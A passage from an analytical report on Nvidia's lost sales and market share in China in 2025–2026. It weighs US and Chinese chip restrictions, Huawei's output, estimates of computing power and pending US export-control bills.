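| January to May 2026 | H200 allowed, licences slow | no known import approvals | no deliveries by May |
| May to July 2026 | about ten buyers cleared | small quotas, for training | under $0.9 billion in the quarter |
| August to October 2026 | H200 licensed | first import licences, most chips kept out | $2.4 billion in the quarter |
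| From November 2026 | no known change for the H200 | large imports still not approved | shipments stopped |

The US and China were each responsible for roughly half of Nvidia's lost H20 sales in 2025. The US blocked the chip for about four months, and China blocked it for the last four and a half months of the year. At the earlier sales rate of $4.6 billion a quarter, the US block cost Nvidia about $6 billion and the Chinese block about $7 billion. Customers may have bought extra H20s in early 2025 because they expected a ban, which would make both estimates too high but wouldn't change the split much.

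The H20 also accounts for most of the drop in IDC's count. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 532,000 fewer cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. At an assumed price of $12,000 each, $4.6 billion would have bought about 383,000 H20s, or 72% of the drop. That share would be 62% at $14,000 each and 86% at $10,000. The rest of the drop could be weaker products that Beijing discouraged, or sales that Nvidia lost to competitors.

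Washington stopped those H20 sales in April 2025, and Beijing kept them from resuming. Washington was the main cause if the question is who started the decline, and Beijing was if the question is who could have ended it in early 2026. Beijing might never have acted so forcefully without the American ban. A Chinese company that planned a data centre around the H20 in March 2025 would have seen Washington forbid the chip in April, promise to allow it again in July and license it in August. Even without orders from Beijing, a cautious buyer would have wanted a supplier that Washington couldn't cut off.

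Huang has repeatedly argued that US controls forced American companies to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, 劉 reports. This explanation leaves out Beijing's role, which Nvidia describes in its own accounts. Huang has an obvious reason to focus on Washington, the government he can lobby most effectively.

For 2026, the evidence points mainly to Beijing as the cause, at least for the H200. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the stockpile is larger than the 572,000 cards Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. It would also have about 1.7 times the computing power of those cards, which are estimated to equal 348,000 H100s. Letting the whole stockpile into mainland China would have put Nvidia ahead of Huawei for the year.

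The American ban on Blackwell chips still matters, though nobody knows how many Beijing would allow in. Beijing has let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, so it might well accept some Blackwells for the same purpose. Chinese buyers want them, and in October dealers on the unofficial market were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server.

### Whether Chinese chips won customers on merit

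The best evidence that a ban reduced Nvidia's sales in China is the price of its chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. A ban would explain the increase because it makes chips scarcer, whereas prices would have fallen if Chinese companies had stopped wanting Nvidia's chips because Huawei's were better.

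Some of that increase was unrelated to either government's actions. Demand for AI computing was growing, memory was scarce, and Huawei raised its prices too. But a tripling in a year suggests that H200s were unusually hard to get.

Nvidia's chips also cost more. The server price works out at 750,000 yuan per H200, about three times what Huawei was quoting for a 950DT. Part of that price covers the rest of the server, and the H200 is twice as fast at arithmetic, so buyers may have paid only slightly more for the same arithmetic speed. The two chips are much closer in memory bandwidth, so on any reasonable assumption buyers paid far more for the same bandwidth with the H200.

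Three of China's largest buyers also ordered weaker Nvidia cards, which is an even stronger sign of demand. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is over five times as many cards as Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, and the list price of about $11,700 per card is higher than Huawei's average price in 2025. The companies may never receive all the cards, since Beijing had discouraged a similar one the year before. They may also have turned to Nvidia because Huawei had sold out. Either way, they were still interested in buying from Nvidia.

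According to ServerNews, Xu argues that Chinese accelerators are slower than imported ones but that customers can rely on getting them. Huawei owes this advantage largely to the US government.

Better Chinese chips were a more plausible cause in 2025, when the alternative was the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. By Epoch AI's ratings, Huawei's 910C has more than five times the H20's arithmetic speed and 80% of its memory bandwidth. A company that wanted to train a model could reasonably have chosen the 910C if its engineers could cope with the software. Huawei's position is weaker against the H200. ABC News reports that some analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable by certain measures, but Reuters says the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match.

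Huawei's progress probably hurt Nvidia's sales most by making it easier for Beijing to restrict them. Officials could turn away the H20 because the 910C could do much of the same work, and they could reserve the H200 for training because Chinese chips were good enough for most inference. Without Huawei's chips, keeping Nvidia out would have left Chinese AI companies short of computing power. The small H200 quotas suggest that Beijing still sees a risk of such a shortage in training.

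## What the figures mean for the export-control debate

Nvidia's lost market share is the best-known argument against the US export controls. Most defenders of the controls accept the loss but say the purpose was always to limit how much computing power China has, not to protect Nvidia's sales. Much of the dispute comes from these two different measures of success.

### The case against the controls

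Jensen Huang says in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* that US export policy "has already largely backfired". He argues that giving up such a large market speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency, while American companies that stayed would spread American technology. The same reasoning underlies his complaint that Nvidia had to hand Huawei a $50 billion market.

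On this view, a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which spends part of the money on its next chip. The buyer's engineers also learn to program in CANN instead of CUDA. The software part of the argument is the most serious, because engineers keep their tools and habits long after a chip is obsolete.

Epoch AI, which thinks Huawei is far behind Nvidia, describes how export controls could strengthen Huawei. In its account, the controls push more work onto Ascend chips, which exposes faults in CANN, Huawei's software for those chips. Huawei fixes the faults and learns early what new models need. As its chips and software improve, developers give it more work. DeepSeek's recent programming tools for Ascend look like an early stage of this process. However, Epoch thinks the process has only just begun and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

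Nvidia would profit if Huang won the argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* reports that John Kennedy, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, skipped a meeting with Huang because he didn't consider him an objective source on chip sales. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to check his numbers, but Epoch's point about software doesn't depend on them.

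### The case for limiting China's computing power

David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, made the fullest recent case for the controls in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He argues that computing power will probably decide the AI contest, because China already has the engineers, energy and money.

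Feith rejects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as a measure of success. He argues that selling more chips there could weaken the United States overall, because Chinese companies would use them to train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both abroad. He wants American chips, cloud services and models to lead in other markets. He cites chip smuggling and complaints about chip shortages from leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek as evidence that the controls work.

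Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working, and thus no reason to loosen them.

The position has support from both parties in Congress. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened Huang's hearing on 3 December by saying that the AI race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected mainly to the Chinese military using American AI technology.

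### Selling older chips and keeping the best

The Trump administration has tried a compromise, licensing the H200 for China but not the newer Blackwell chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces this easing to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in October 2025.

In theory, selling H200s to China takes customers from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers on CUDA, while American labs stay a generation ahead. McGuire writes that concern about competition from Huawei partly motivated the H200 decision.

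Huang supports something close to this. According to crypto.news, he said in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but that he also wanted to offer China the most competitive chips possible. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the December hearing repeats that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. It doesn't specify how far behind the chips for China should be, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

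McGuire considers the H200 a large concession. It has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Washington had previously allowed. When he wrote, Huawei planned nothing faster than the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT, which should match the H200's arithmetic speed, to early 2027.

The positions make these predictions:

| Position | Nvidia's share in China | China's computing power |
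|---|---|---|
| Against the controls | falls, to Huawei's benefit | recovers as Huawei grows |
| For the controls | falls | stays far below the US total and below what China would have bought |
| Sell older chips | holds up, at Huawei's expense | grows, but the US keeps its lead |

Critics and defenders of export controls both expect Nvidia's share to fall, so the October figures are consistent with either view, whether that share is 34% or 8%. Estimates of total computing power are a better test.

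The compromise has hardly been tested, because Beijing kept most of the H200s out. McGuire had called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. But when Beijing got permission for better chips, it restricted those too. Some officials may still be holding out for Blackwells, as Feith suggests, but protecting Chinese chipmakers now looks like the simpler explanation.

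### Estimates of US and Chinese totals

The main estimates for 2026 compare Huawei with Nvidia or with all US production. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Feith cites, counts in B300-equivalents. The table converts each of these to 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalents in McGuire's rows are calculated from the percentages and chip numbers he gives.

| Estimate for 2026 | US or Nvidia, H100-equivalents | Huawei, H100-equivalents | Huawei as a percentage |
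|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 16–17 million (US) | 140,000–400,000 | 1–2% |
| McGuire, median case | about 33 million (Nvidia) | about 650,000 | 2% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | about 33 million (Nvidia) | about 1.3 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 | just under 4% |

Epoch's estimate for Huawei looks the most reliable, because its 2025 figure was close to IDC's count. The Institute for Progress's estimate is probably too low, because the 572,000 cards Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 come to about 348,000 H100-equivalents, already near the top of the institute's range for the whole year.

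McGuire also underestimated Huawei. His median case for 2025 was 400,000 chips, and he presented 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. IDC later counted 812,000. Anyone who used the lower estimates to argue that Huawei could barely make AI chips was wrong about the volume by a factor of two. The larger conclusion still holds, because even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

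Huawei is not all of China, however. Adding the other sources gives a rough figure for the computing power that China is gaining within its borders in 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese makers, if their cards are as fast as Huawei's | 1.03 million |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, at Epoch's median for 2025 | 480,000 |
| Weaker Nvidia cards that need no licence | 150,000–300,000 |
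| H200s on the mainland | about 40,000 |
| Total | about 2.6–2.7 million |

The second row assumes that Huawei keeps its 46% of Chinese makers' card shipments. Its total is probably too high, since some of the other makers' cards are much cheaper and presumably slower, but it is still only 11–12% of Nvidia's output. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at around a million H100-equivalents, would add to this total.

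In 2025 Nvidia produced about five times as much computing power as China had installed at the end of that year. Nvidia made around 4.5 million chips, four fifths of them Blackwells according to McGuire, or roughly 10 million H100-equivalents. Feith puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 1.8 million.

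Nvidia's output is an imperfect substitute for a US total, because Nvidia sells worldwide and other American companies design AI chips too. Some of Nvidia's chips end up in China. These limitations probably don't affect the comparison much.

On these figures, Huawei's output of computing power is rising by about two thirds in 2026, while Nvidia's is more than doubling, so China is gaining computing power quickly but still falling further behind. Relative computing power is the right measure if the controls are meant to influence which country has the best models. If they are meant to prevent a particular military use, the absolute amount matters more, and China may already have enough. At good efficiency, 10,000 Huawei 910Cs could do the arithmetic for a training run the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's in about six weeks.

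#### What the $50 billion would have bought

Huang's figure of $50 billion gives a rough idea of how much computing power the controls have kept out of China. Nvidia's revenue for its financial year to January 2027 should be about $424 billion, if the last quarter matches its forecast. Another $50 billion would be about 12% of that, and 12% of the computing power Nvidia makes in a year is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

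If the controls cost Nvidia $50 billion a year in Chinese sales, they are keeping out about three times as much computing power as Huawei makes, and China's supply for 2026 would roughly double without them. The $50 billion figure, the best-known one used by critics of the controls, is therefore good evidence for the defenders, who want China to have less computing power.

Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, and the shares and dollar amounts attributed to Bernstein imply a whole Chinese market of $24–25 billion, so Huawei didn't take over a $50 billion market. The rest of the $50 billion would have bought chips that nobody in China received. Huang may still turn out to be right, since Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $58 billion of AI chips in 2030.

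Beijing is responsible for some of China's shortage. If the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is right, China could have had another 600,000 H100-equivalents without any change in US rules. Defenders of the US controls can't credit them with that part of the gap.

### Whether an H200 replaces a Huawei card or adds to it

The case for selling older chips to China depends on each Nvidia sale taking a sale from Huawei, which doesn't happen when Huawei is sold out. Suppose Chinese companies want 300 cards and Huawei can make 150. If Washington then allows in 100 H200s, some buyers will choose them over Huawei cards, but other buyers will take those Huawei cards, and Huawei will still sell 150. China will have 250 cards instead of 150, with 50 orders still unfilled.

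By Xu's account, Huawei was in this position in 2026.

The table applies the argument to the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong and Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei cards for 2026. An average Huawei card in that estimate counts as 0.59 H100-equivalents (880,000 ÷ 1.5 million), and an H200 counts as 1.

| Huawei cards that each H200 replaces | Huawei cards sold | Combined computing power, H100-equivalents | Huawei's share of these cards |
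|---|---|---|---|
| No H200s allowed in | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.5 million | 1.48 million | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 million | 1.30 million | 67% |
| 1 | 900,000 | 1.13 million | 60% |
| 1.7 | 480,000 | 880,000 | 44% |

If Huawei still sells all its chips, the H200s raise the combined computing power by 68%. If each H200 replaced one Huawei card, the total would still rise by 28%, because the H200 is faster. Each H200 would have to replace 1.7 Huawei cards for China to gain no computing power.

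The second row also shows that market share can mislead. Huawei's share drops from 100% to 71% even though it loses no sales. An official who wanted to weaken Huawei could call that drop a success, although the only real change would be that China had more computing power.

McGuire used a much larger number, 3 million H200s in 2026. On Epoch's figures, that many would supply 3.4 times as much computing power as Huawei's entire output, so China would have far more computing power with them even if Huawei sold nothing. McGuire estimated that China could not make that much computing power in a year on its own until 2028 or 2029. Split equally between Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips could fill four data centres, each almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

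Actual US policy allowed far fewer chips, at most about a million H200s. That would still more than double Huawei's contribution and lift China's supply for 2026 from 11–12% of Nvidia's output to about 16%. Defenders of the sales could fairly say that the United States would keep a large lead, and opponents could just as fairly say that Chinese labs would have far more computing power.

The result differs for a weak chip. An H20 is worth only 0.15 H100-equivalents, so China's total would fall if more than about one H20 in four replaced a Huawei card. This is the best numerical argument for selling older or slower chips, but it has two weaknesses. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, against about 2.6 for the average Huawei card, so it would add to China's capacity for generating answers even if every H20 replaced a Huawei card. Beijing can also refuse a chip that harms its own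 chipmakers more than it helps its AI companies, as it largely did with the H20.

The strongest reply to the addition argument is that H200s sold in 2026 could replace Huawei cards in 2028. Huawei orders wafers and invests based on what it expects to sell, so its managers might order and invest less if they thought Nvidia would soon be back. This is plausible, but Beijing's rules for state-funded data centres and its preference for Chinese chips in inference protect much of Huawei's business.

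The replacement argument will get stronger when Huawei has cards to spare. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity, so output could rise quickly once memory supply no longer limits it. Xu expected supply to catch up with demand around 2029. Selling older Nvidia chips would hurt Huawei more then than in 2026, but Washington has tried it in the opposite order.

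### Whether Huawei would have grown anyway

Feith argues that the controls didn't create China's drive for self-sufficiency. China came to dominate or master high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, electric vehicles, shipbuilding, drones and telecoms without comparable US controls. By that reasoning, Beijing would have built up Huawei's AI chips whatever Washington did.

These examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, though a cutoff may still affect how fast it does so. Beijing's self-sufficiency targets had little effect on Nvidia's sales before the controls. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency", ABC News reported in June. The controls very probably helped Huawei find its first large customers.

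The export controls on AI chips matter much less to Huawei's sales now, because a company that already sells every card it makes can't sell more when a competitor is absent. Nvidia's absence may let Huawei charge more and plan with more confidence. But critics who say the controls as a whole helped Huawei are overlooking the limits on memory and chipmaking tools, which hold down its output.

IDC's figures also weaken the claim that Huawei gained the share Nvidia lost, since smaller makers together gained more of it than Huawei did. Critics would have a stronger case if they said that Chinese chipmakers as a group had benefited.

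Feith's claim that Huawei is falling further behind needs qualifying too. He told the committee in June that the gap between the two companies' best chips could widen to 17 times by 2027, from between five and eight times. Huawei has since moved up the schedule for its next chips. If it delivers them as planned, the gap at 4-bit precision could shrink to about four times by late 2027.

### Whether the lost revenue slows Nvidia

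A chip company pays for its next design with sales of the current one, so the United States could in principle lose its lead if its chip companies lost a large market. McGuire writes that Nvidia got 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls.

There is no sign of such damage yet. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Sales of less advanced chips to China brought in $2.4 billion, or 2% of that quarter's revenue. Nvidia had trouble keeping up with American demand when McGuire wrote, so it probably sold many of the chips it couldn't sell to China to other customers.

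Making chips for China can also use up memory needed for chips for Americans. An H200 uses 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 uses 288. The memory in 600,000 H200s would be enough for about 294,000 B300s, which would have slightly more total computing power than the H200s. Memory makers can't move finished stacks from one product to another, but they can choose which stacks to make next. While memory is scarce, Huang's principle that America should get the most chips conflicts with his wish to sell more to China.

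The objection would be stronger if American companies cut their spending on data centres. Nvidia would then have more need for a Chinese market worth $50 billion a year, but its former customers there might already have rewritten their software for Ascend.

The argument that export controls cost American companies sales is already stronger for chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers undercut American ones by selling China tools that US companies can't. Controls that the allies don't share can cost American companies sales without keeping the machines out of China.

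### Whether Huawei could become an exporter

Critics fear that Huawei will use its protected home market to build up an export business, as Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars have done. The first principle in Huang's written statement is that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

Defenders of the controls fear instead that Chinese cloud companies will fill data centres around the world with American chips. McGuire wrote that no company headquartered in China owned and ran a large AI cluster abroad at the time, and that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributed both to a shortage of chips. Selling China more chips could therefore create the foreign competition that the sales were meant to prevent.

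Feith gives some reason to doubt that Chinese companies were so absent. He told the committee that Washington stopped enforcing one set of rules in May 2025 without replacing it. He believed that their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore were then able to buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months.

Huawei has almost nothing to export for now, as Xu admits, and interest from governments such as Malaysia's has yet to turn into large orders. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Epoch estimates that Huawei could produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but a foreign government needs only enough cards for one project. The critics' warning about exports is reasonable as a forecast for the end of the decade, but the 2026 figures can't confirm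 or refute it.

### Bills and rules in December 2026

Congress is close to writing tighter limits into law. On 3 December Scott agreed to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and negotiators expected to release the full text within days.

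| Bill | Main provisions | Source of computing power it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; also covers remote access | future Nvidia sales and rented chips |
| Chip Security Act | requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | smuggled chips |
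| MATCH Act | restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines; gives allies 150 days to align their rules | future output of Huawei and other Chinese makers |

None of this was law on 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance if they stay in the text. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). But provisions can be removed late, as in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, taken out of the package. Senator Jim Banks, who championed both that measure and the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang now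 claimed to support it.

The ban on Blackwells would change little at first, since Washington has never allowed their sale to China. It would mainly stop the president from reversing that policy for 18 months, down from the two years a House committee backed in January. The H200 would remain available under licence, subject to the new 30-day review.

The Chip Security Act could have a larger effect on China's current supply. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips added about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, 12 times the computing power of the H200s known to have reached the mainland since. But the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the security measures. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would bring in computing power equal to more than half of Huawei's annual output before that deadline.

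*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out another weakness in that version, which lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back in time. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, and Nvidia's trouble in accounting for Megaspeed's chips shows why it matters. The department could choose location checks instead. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that companies renting out its chips outside the United States would have to use its tracking software.

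Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important issue, because a machine lets China make chips for years, while a finished chip adds computing power only once. An earlier version of the equipment measure banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it so that companies would need US permission instead. When lawmakers first moved to put the three measures in the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

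For now, the Commerce Department's rules are in force, including case-by-case licences for the H200 and November's limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate Banking Committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The October figures in Washington

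The October market shares have played little visible part in this debate. In his opening statement, Scott mentioned market share only to say that it was not the purpose of the race, and he gave no numbers. Huang mentioned neither Huawei nor any market share in his written statement for the same hearing, although he had often used Nvidia's fall from 95% to zero in China as an argument. The clearest connection is in the press, where 凤凰网's account of the Reuters story puts Huang's complaint about the $50 billion market next to IDC's count.

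Earlier versions of the same argument have had more influence. Fear of Huawei's rise helped bring about the H200 decision in December 2025, ten months before IDC's figures appeared. When Feith asked in June whether US market share in China was the right test, he was answering an argument his audience already knew.

IDC's 34% share for Nvidia would be awkward for both critics and defenders of the controls. Huang can't easily cite it after saying that Nvidia's share is zero, and citing it during a smuggling investigation would invite questions about how 678,000 Nvidia cards reached China. Defenders would have to explain the same cards. The shares that iXBT reported, 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia, would suit the critics much better, but they were probably a forecast, and a senator who quoted them as actual results would be repeating 快科技's mistake.
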